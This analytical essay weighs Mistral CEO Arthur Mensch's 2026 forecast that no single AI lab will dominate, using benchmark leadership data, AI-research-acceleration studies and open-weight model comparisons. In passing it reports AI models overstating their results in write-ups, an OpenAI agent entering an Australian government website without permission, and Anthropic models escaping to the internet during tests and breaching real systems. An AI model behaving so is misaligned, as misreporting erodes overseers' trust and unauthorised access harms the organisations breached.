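# Arthur Mensch's argument that no single AI winner will emerge

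## What Mensch said, and what "no single winner" could mean

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. In July 2026 he told The Economist that economic and geopolitical realities would keep one or two models from dominating AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much investment and some national policy depend on how many of these companies will still matter in ten years.

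The interview is probably the podcast episode listed in *How Europe can compete on AI*, a mid-July entry on the news-feed aggregator Feedbagel. In the entry's one-line summary, the boss of Mistral argues that models don't need to be super-intelligent or American to be useful. Neither Mensch's name nor the publisher's appears there, so only the date and subject suggest that this is the same interview. The claim that such models can be useful is also weaker than the claim that no company will dominate, because a French model could be useful to thousands of companies and still have 2% of the market. Mensch gave fuller reasons in other interviews and posts during 2026, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

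He was 34 that summer. He grew up near Paris, studied at two elite engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, and worked at Google DeepMind until he left at 30 to start Mistral. He founded it in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, with Timothée Lacroix, an old college friend, and Guillaume Lample, who came from Meta, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune profile, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* The founders wanted to open up the technology they had been building in private for American labs. Mistral now makes models for coding, transcription and reading documents, and helps customers run them on their own machines. TIME (2026) noted that this appeals to companies and governments that want to keep sensitive data in-house.

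Mensch stands to gain if people believe him. Mistral sells an alternative to the leaders, and in January he estimated that a quarter of its business comes directly from worries about dependence on foreigners. The French government holds an indirect stake in the company, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), though Mensch denies that Mistral is the president's personal project. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, remarked that the argument in one of Mensch's LinkedIn posts conveniently ends at Mistral's own products. None of this makes him wrong, and his competitors have just as much interest in the opposite forecast.

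### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. Customers can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its maker or the maker's cloud partners. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the billions of numbers that training produces) and run or adapt the model on their own machines. Mensch usually calls such models "open source", though strictly that would also mean publishing the training data and code, which the makers of open-weight models mostly keep private.

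Both kinds need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and running time used to train and operate a model. Customers usually pay for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), a CNBC interview with Mensch of 2 June, the host Arjun Kharpal explained that longer requests use more tokens, and that AI companies count tokens to measure and charge for use.

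A winner-takes-most market is one in which one or two firms end up with most of the sales and can keep them. Much of the theory comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *Network effects, origin stories, and the evolution of tech*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Arthur said that in the standard account, a company that grows very large runs into diminishing returns, and several companies end up sharing the market. He noticed that in technology, returns often increase with size instead, so being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

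AI could fit this pattern. Labs spend sales revenue on compute, use the compute to build better models, and sell more as a result. Customers who have built their software around one model face lock-in, meaning that switching suppliers has become costly. A lab with the best model can also use it to help build the next one. For Mensch to be right, stronger forces must counteract these advantages.

### Why Mensch expects many suppliers

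Mensch's argument starts from the claim that know-how is widely shared. In mid-January, on Big Technology Podcast's *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* (2026), he discussed what the AI business looks like if all the leading models perform the same. According to AI Productivity's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch*, he estimated that about ten labs in the world know how to build such models and said that techniques pass freely between their teams, so nobody can keep an edge for long through model design alone. That summary is loose, and gives Mistral less than half its real valuation, but the point fits what he has said elsewhere. He also said on the podcast that some rivals were spending billions on "assets that are depreciating fairly fast because those are commodities", a remark that the consultancy Global Advisors (2026) commented on. By October, according to Rakt's *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude*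 (2026), he was saying that Mistral was only months behind the American labs. In August, however, Nolan had judged its models uncompetitive with the best American systems and with some Chinese ones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that the leading labs have been accumulating small improvements that double or triple the speed at which they can train a model on the same hardware. He said labs like Mistral can catch up, but the real advantage is being able to test new ideas quickly and repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute. On this view, leaks of older techniques hardly matter because the leaders have already moved on to newer ones.

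A follower who is always three months behind fits both accounts. While progress is steady, that lag is a minor disadvantage. If AI begins to speed up AI research, three months could come to matter as much as a year does now, and the leader would pull away even though every secret got out eventually. In *Arthur Mensch*, a profile on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, Mensch accepts that AI can accelerate research. But he rejects the "singularity", a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, because he thinks the idea assumes that nothing causes friction. His position may well be right, but it is an assertion, and a good part of his case depends on it.

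Later in January, Mensch said in an interview with Axios at Davos that "the model layer is a free layer", as quoted in Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026). His example was a lab that spends $10 billion on training a frontier model, only for an open-weight model to match it three months later. To earn its money back before then, the lab would need about $3.3 billion a month on top of the cost of running the model. With a year's head start, it would need a quarter of that each month. This process is called commoditization, in which rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. Mensch put open models two to three months behind the best closed ones, and much of the pressure came from Chinese companies that give strong models away.

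The arithmetic holds only if customers leave as soon as a matching model appears, and Mensch himself has argued that leaving is hard. In the LinkedIn post that Stan reported in early July, he warned companies that closed providers were gaining "immense leverage" over them. Once a customer connects a model to its internal information, he wrote, the provider sees that information and learns from it, and providers have a history of targeting their most successful customers. (Stan found some basis for the complaint about data retention, but noted that Mensch offered no evidence that providers use customers' information to pick their targets.) In October he described a power that sellers of a true commodity don't have, saying that whoever owns a closed model sets the price, the uses allowed and the versions that stay available (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting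 frontier AI*).

The two positions can be reconciled, because leverage over customers is the danger and free models let them escape it. But then the result depends on customers actually switching, and having a cheap substitute available doesn't guarantee that they will. There is some movement in his direction. Nolan reported a shift towards software that lets a company swap one model for another, which Washington's suspension of an Anthropic model in June had sped up.

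Low prices don't guarantee many sellers either. Memory chips are close to a commodity, yet a handful of companies, the largest of them South Korean, make nearly all of them. Even a free model also needs computing power to run, and in June Mensch told CNBC that tokens were in short supply because there were not enough chips or memory to meet demand. He described Mistral's business as "transforming electrons into tokens", which explains why the company has committed €4 billion to data centers. Kharpal compared that figure with the $700 billion or more that the big American cloud companies were spending in 2026 alone. If computing power is scarce, free models shift the competition to who has the most of it, and there the Americans are even further ahead.

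Mensch also thinks that customers need different things. On the January podcast, as quoted by Global Advisors, he compared AI systems with people, saying that no human can do every task, so solving problems takes some specialization. The practical reason to specialize is that a manufacturer has images, sensor readings and technical documents that never appeared on the public internet, so a general model has not been trained on them. At Davos he gave the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines and an investor in Mistral. Mistral helps ASML apply AI to mechanical and physical engineering.

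He also described how corporate AI projects get stuck. A prototype automates the easy 80% of a task and impresses the executives, but then fails on the other 20%. To fix it, the company has to repeatedly watch for failures, find patterns in them and get the right data for each kind. A company that does this owns something a competitor can't get by renting a better model. Mensch presumably meant this when he told TIME that customers should take AI systems and "make them their own".

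This argument is more convincing for aircraft than for email. In an undated interview quoted in the *Arthur Mensch* profile, he said that customers use closed models for "very generic workloads" such as chatbots, and look for something they control when they are building airplanes or better machines. He thereby concedes the generic work to the leaders, and that work may be most of the market. He told CNBC that coding was driving demand. Writing software at a bank is not very different from writing it at a carmaker, so tailoring matters least in work that currently brings in much of the money.

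### AI as energy

Mensch's political reason is that states will not accept dependence on a foreign supplier, and he nearly always explains it by comparing AI with energy. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports that he told students in January that the job was to "transform megawatts into intelligence". On CNBC in June, he said that countries import energy but also produce their own, and that a company's board should similarly want its tokens to come from several parts of the world, because a provider may be subject to a foreign government's laws and "you never know what can happen". Europe was starting to look at AI the way it has looked at gas.

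Mensch gave the fullest version of this argument in *Who Controls AI?* (2026), a panel discussion at the RAISE Summit in Paris on 8 July. He argued that the AI economy is about as large as the energy economy, and that a state should plan for both with security of supply, affordability and sustainability in mind. A state will import some of its AI, he said, but importing too much makes it dependent, so it should also build the technology itself and export some to gain leverage over others. He was describing sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or company can control and keep running without a foreign supplier's permission. Armies have the most obvious need for it. At Davos, Mensch said that a deterrent is no longer a deterrent if it depends on a foreign country that may not always share your aims.

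The comparison with energy partly holds. Energy has many suppliers, and governments do pay extra to avoid relying on any one of them. But oil is much the same whoever pumps it, while a better model produces better tokens. A country that turns down the best model for finding flaws in its software in order to stay independent will have weaker defenses. States also depend on rivals when the price is good, even after saying they won't. For years, several European states bought much of their gas from Russia because it was cheap and the pipelines were there, and they continued long after people had pointed out the danger.

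Mensch's remarks to the summit were mostly about what states ought to do, whereas the claim in The Economist is a forecast. In May he warned French lawmakers that Europe had two years to act or become a customer of American and Chinese suppliers, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. The warning makes sense only if lasting dependence is a real possibility. A charitable reading is that he expects many suppliers to survive because people will take warnings like his seriously.

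He is also a more careful forecaster than some accounts suggest. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, predicted on the RAISE panel that open-source building blocks will be dominant in AI within five to ten years, but CEOInterviews.AI's introduction to the panel attributes the prediction to Mensch, who was also on it. Mensch said that so many people need an open platform that it will "eventually" succeed, and immediately asked how to finance it.

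### Three claims in one phrase

"No single winner" covers at least three claims. The first is that no lab will keep a lasting lead in what its models can do. The second is that no one or two firms will take most of the revenue and hold on to it. The third is that no one or two suppliers will be acceptable everywhere in the world. Mensch's argument about the spread of know-how bears mainly on the first claim, his arguments about cheap open models and tailoring on the second, and his energy argument on the third.

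Suppose five labs take turns having the best model, none for more than a few months, but most companies have built their software around the two labs they signed with first, and those two collect 80% of all sales. Mensch would be right about capability and wrong about revenue. Now suppose France, India and Singapore run their armed forces and tax offices on models they control. Such contracts might come to 5% of world spending, so the same two labs would still have most of the revenue, but Mensch would be right about suppliers. He could also be wrong about capability and right about revenue, if one lab were two years ahead of everybody but most businesses bought something cheaper because they had no use for the best model. This is close to the point in the podcast summary that a model needn't be super-intelligent to be useful.

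It would be evidence against the claim about capability if one developer stayed ahead of all the others, across a broad range of tasks, for longer than a rival needs to release its next generation of models. A year is a reasonable threshold. A growing lead would be stronger evidence. Mensch predicts a lead of a few months that keeps passing from one developer to another. Public rankings can mislead because a lab may be using a better model internally than any it sells.

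If winning is measured by revenue, strong evidence against Mensch would be two firms holding well over half of worldwide sales year after year while close substitutes cost much less. A large market share alone would not refute him, because young markets are often concentrated for a while. Profit would also matter, since a firm that keeps its customers by selling below cost has not yet won. Revenue also undercounts the use of open-weight models. A company that downloads one and runs it on its own machines may generate billions of tokens a day without paying the model's maker, so the leaders' share of revenue can be far larger than their share of use.

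Testing the claim about suppliers requires looking at what governments and large companies do, not what they say about sovereignty. Mensch would be wrong if ministries, armies and manufacturers outside the United States and China relied on the same one or two foreign models for critical work, had no fallback, and continued this way after seeing a government cut off access. It is harder to say what counts in his favor. Mistral still depends on American chips, as Nolan pointed out, so a French ministry that switches to Mistral has moved only part of its dependence to a French supplier. Mensch answers that sovereignty means having "some decent weight on the value chain", not isolation. He told CNBC that the chip industry already works this way, with Dutch machines, Taiwanese and South Korean factories and American designs all depending on one another.

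Counting firms can also miss what Mensch cares about most. If four or five American companies competed with closed models, that would satisfy every version of "no one or two", but Europe would still be buying nearly all its AI from abroad. In another undated quotation in the *Arthur Mensch* profile, he said the real opposition is between closed providers exporting centralized AI to the whole world and an open kind of AI to which many actors contribute. His forecast in The Economist could therefore come true without the open kind prevailing.

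## The lead among the strongest models, 2025 to 2026

Mensch predicts a short lead that keeps changing hands. Testing this requires a common scale for models released months or years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a good one, though it misses some things that matter here.

### How the index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It soon stops being informative, because once every good model gets 95% of it right, it can no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, using a statistical method similar to ones from educational testing. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model rates as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard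 if capable models do badly on it. Both can be estimated because enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

On a benchmark of difficulty D, a model of capability C should score about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The score is 50% when C equals D, and the curve flattens toward 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones.

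Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The research organization METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of that time horizon.

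Highly specialized models can excel in their own field but score low on the index, so the index will miss much of what Mensch says customers should want. Developers can also tune models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it had 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October Fable 5.1 was at 166, and by November Astra was at 169, though presumably neither model had changed. A change of statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Publications* page dates to 4 November, may account for some of Astra's rise. Revisions of two or three points are often larger than the gap between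 first and second place.

The index is also least certain at the top, where models compete for first place. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple version of the method. A model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, gets an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4, because the test has few questions left that the model can't answer.

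### Who has been first

The table lists each model that took or shared first place from the start of 2025. Scores up to June 2026 come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September. Later scores come from separate Epoch reports, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |
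| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
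| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| Fall 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166, later 169 |
| Fall 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

In July 2026 the technology analyst Ben Evans (2026) wrote that the top labs had overtaken each other every month or two since the beginning of 2025, and that none had a sustainable lead. The dates only partly support this claim. From 1 January 2025 until Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, OpenAI held first place for all but 39 days. Google led for 16 days and later for another 23. If a lasting lead means a year in first place, OpenAI came close to one.

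Mensch's claim still holds because OpenAI's lead was usually small. OpenAI began 2025 about 7.5 points ahead of any other company, but on 20 January the Chinese lab DeepSeek cut that to three points with its R1 model. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro was 3.4 points ahead of the best model from any other company, and in early February 2026 GPT-5.3 Codex was ahead by 1.2. The biggest lead after January 2025 came on 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro beat Anthropic's best public model by 5.8 points. That lead was equal to five months of progress at the usual rate, but it was gone 47 days later. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so Fable 5 may not actually have been ahead.

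The record score rose less than one point between April and mid-August that year, although the trend implied a rise of more than four. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI previewed Sol to selected partners on 26 June, while a US government order was keeping Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. It scored 161.1, which Evans called roughly at par with Fable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July with 161.6.

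Progress picked up again in the fall. GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead, but Lee found that it was first only in some subjects. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 had caught up with GPT-6 Astra overall, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than any Google model had been since February.

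Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch scored the model at 174, against a previous high of 169. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead equaled a little over four months of progress. On 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

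OpenAI must already have been far along with GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out, since it can't have done four months of work in eight days. The five-point gap was between two products on sale on a particular Monday, and the labs themselves were probably much closer together. The 5.8-point gap in April probably also overstated the distance between the labs, since Anthropic can hardly have made it up from scratch in seven weeks.

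Which of the two November models was better depended on the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ran recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and they judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, saw no appreciable difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. A lead that shows up only on long or very difficult tasks is real, but most customers wouldn't notice it.

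### Ten labs that know how, three that have led

On the January 2026 podcast, Mensch explained this by saying that about ten labs share the know-how. The index supports his count. In mid-August 2026, ten companies had a model within 14 points of the record, which put them within a year of the front: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Thinking Machines in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Eight of the ten were within about six months.

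Mistral was not on the list. Its highest-scoring model, Mistral Medium 3.5 from April 2026, scored 142.5, almost exactly what OpenAI's o1 had scored 16 months earlier. The claim about know-how concerns Mistral's general models, though these may be a poor measure of the value of its specialized work.

Of the ten companies, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. xAI came closest to joining them in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored within 0.6 points of the record. If know-how were enough to take the lead, a fourth company should have held it by now, at least for a few weeks.

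So techniques seem to spread, and they get a company to within six months or a year of the leaders. Taking the lead requires something else, probably money for compute. Ben Evans, who mostly agrees with Mensch, wrote that it was unclear what barriers to entry there were "beyond cash". But needing this much cash is a high barrier, and it could limit the number of possible leaders to three or four even though everyone knows the techniques.

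In one version of the argument, money stops mattering. AI Productivity adds to its summary of the podcast that models converge once training uses roughly 10^26 operations, because returns to further computing start to diminish there. If so, the leaders would be slowing down while the followers caught up. Instead, the record score on the index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is faster than the trend, even allowing a few points for revisions to the index, so this part of the argument looks wrong.

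### AI that speeds up its own research

The best argument against Mensch is that leads could start to compound. Labs increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more of the research that produces still more capable AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, the process needs no human help. The institute considers it uncertain how far and how fast this will go.

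Suppose a lab is five points ahead and its models let it progress at 28 points a year, while everyone else stays at 14. After a year it is 19 points ahead, and its rivals would need 16 months at their own pace to reach where it is now. But if the rivals speed up just as much, the lead stays at five points, which they would cover in about two months instead of four. Faster research therefore favors the leader only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals.

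There is decent evidence that AI research has already sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's early November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

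Models' research ability is easier to test from outside. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the model under test decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of running time on one Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

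Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0).

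This last number is the one that could weaken Mensch's argument. If it held for the labs' real research, a lab three months ahead would get twice as much from each hour of experiments as its nearest rival, as if it had twice the computing capacity.

There is good reason to doubt that it carries over in full to real research, since the tasks were small and had quick, clear scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found no acceleration in the quality of the final results, which has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a decent answer, but the quality of their final results has not improved at the same rate.

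They also looked for original ideas, and found no component that was new to the literature in 540 solutions that models had chosen to submit or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the human experts' solutions combined known methods, as the better models' solutions did. The experts didn't invent anything either, so a 40-hour exercise may be a poor place to look for inventions.

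A second test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), measured directly whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of the human paper, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

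This is only one innovation, and a model might do better on another. Still, the two tests are consistent. Current models are good at tuning and combining known methods, and poor at finding new ones. This weakness may not reassure followers much, because the small improvements that Stuart Russell credits for the leaders' advantage probably consist largely of tuning and combining.

Limited compute could slow the process down. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limits on compute and the need to collect data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that might remain even if the agents improve. Mensch's word "friction" is reasonable for these, but scarce compute slows a poorer lab more than a rich one, so this kind of friction wouldn't help Mistral catch up.

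So far the speed-up has not put one company far ahead of the rest. METR's estimate of it concerns Anthropic, yet after a year of that speed-up OpenAI was level with Anthropic. OpenAI also uses its models to help develop new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stage of training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a rather vague prompt. In its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

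A more likely way for Mensch's forecast to fail is for two labs to pull ahead of the rest. He said that one *or two* models would not dominate, and in November the top two came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was within a few points of the lead in October. If it stays that close, the forecast holds, at least for capability. If it falls a year behind while Anthropic and OpenAI keep trading first place, Mensch is wrong.

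### Models that nobody outside can test

The index leaves out the models that labs use internally, which matter most for compounding. In August 2026, when Fable 5 still held the record in Epoch's data, OpenAI's unreleased Astra model had just solved ten more major open problems in mathematics, according to AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*. Anthropic was slightly ahead on the index that month, but OpenAI may well have been in front once unreleased models were counted.

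Public rankings omit models that are never released, though their developers still learn from building them. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported that on 28 September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards.

The hidden gap could support either side of the argument. If every leading lab is about four months ahead of its own products, the public gaps roughly match the real ones. But if one lab is four months ahead and another is a year ahead, the race may be nearly over without outsiders knowing. The quick replies in June and November suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, hold back similar amounts, but they aren't evidence about a lab that chooses not to reply.

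### Amodei's waiting period

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation under which a lab with a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A lab could presumably keep using its older models during the wait, so it would lose only the extra speed that the new model brings. If the new model would have doubled the lab's pace from 14 to 28 points a year, the lab would lose between 2.3 and 3.5 points, around half to two-thirds of the lead that Fable 5.2 had on its release. If the new model would have added only a fifth to the pace, the lab would lose less than a point. The rule therefore slows a lab most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the case that threatens Mensch's forecast.

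The effect of the wait in Amodei's plan on the order of the labs depends on which labs must observe it. If every lab waits the same number of days after reaching the same level, followers draw closer during the leader's wait and fall back during their own. If the rule covers only American companies, labs elsewhere gain up to three months each time. The plan would also place evaluators inside the labs, which might give governments a better idea of how far ahead the unreleased models are.

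Mensch had rejected slowing down before the proposal came out. Amodei had urged labs in September to improve their models more slowly, and on 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reported. He said that companies need systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools can act unexpectedly, and that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for this. Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

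He had some grounds for the charge. That same month an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission, and in July Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into real organizations' systems. But a negligent lab can still be right that faster research is dangerous, and Mensch addressed only the negligence in his answer.

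In the same interview he called the American labs' lead "not extremely large" and said Mistral's next-generation model would close the gap "very significantly", now that the company was raising the capital to train bigger models. On the index, Mistral was more than a year behind. A wait that applies only to models much stronger than today's would probably not hold Mistral back soon, and if it held back the American labs, Mistral would have a smaller gap to close.

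## Chinese open-weight models and the price of AI

Mensch expects free models to keep any leader from charging high prices for long. His prediction holds only if someone keeps giving strong models away, and in 2026 mostly Chinese companies did. In October, Chinese models took the top seven places in the open-weight ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and Mistral's new Large 4 came eighth (송, 2026, *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*).

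### The releases of 2026

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the largest of the main releases. Moonshot began selling access to it on 16 July and published the weights ten days later. Moonshot's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up largely of small sub-networks, only some of which run for each token. It selects 16 of its 896 experts per token, so only 104 billion parameters are used. This saves computation but not memory, because a host still has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters loaded.

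Three days after K3 went on sale, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). DeepSeek had previewed V4 by April, and the largest version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its later V4.1 Flash is much cheaper to use than K3 and scored 39.5 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, just below the large Qwen 3.8 at 39.9. K3 scored 43.6, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 44.8. Xiaomi, which is better known for phones, ranked first among open models with 46.3.

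Licenses determine who may sell access to these models. Epoch AI classifies the licenses for DeepSeek's V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's earlier K2.6 as unrestricted. Moonshot released K3 under its own license, which restricts commercial hosting above $20 million a year in revenue. A small company can host K3 fairly freely, but a big cloud provider presumably needs a deal with Moonshot.

### How far behind they are

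In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months, or about seven points on its index. Its newest estimate for general capability, from May 2026, puts the gap over the preceding year at four months, or eight points, which Mantell and Stewart described as a slight widening.

The gap in months doesn't match the gap in points well. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is about seven months of progress. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May data, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

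The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags in its own tests. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026) and found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. A lag of four to eight months is therefore a safer summary than four.

K3 came closer than that in coding. On the nine coding benchmarks that Moonshot reported, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Anthropic's Fable 5 on three. One of the three wins over Fable 5 is doubtful because Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also beat both models in front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

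The headline was exaggerated. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, according to Moonshot's own figures. The Decoder reported that CAISI also found K3 far behind American models at exploiting software flaws, though CAISI based that finding on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The most recent measurements are in security. The British institute AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven by mid-2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. Anthropic researchers quoted by Willison (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involved breaking into programs. It took full control in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April,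 and none for GLM-5.2.

Nobody in these sources has measured the overall gap since the closed labs' big releases in the fall. An open model that matched Fable 5 in July and did not improve after that would have been about 11 points behind the record by November. Newer open models will have narrowed that gap somewhat.

### The "fairy tale"

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Mensch told Bloomberg Television that "China is not behind the West" and called claims of a lag a "fairy tale", as quoted in Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* (2026). He added that China's open-source technology was "probably stressing the CEOs in the US". Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind. He thought Chinese labs had shown they could catch up but had not yet shown they could invent something beyond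 the frontier.

On the day Mensch spoke, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 nine months earlier. The lag was real, and every general estimate since then has shown one. Hassabis was more accurate about its size, but Mensch was right that it was short enough to worry American executives.

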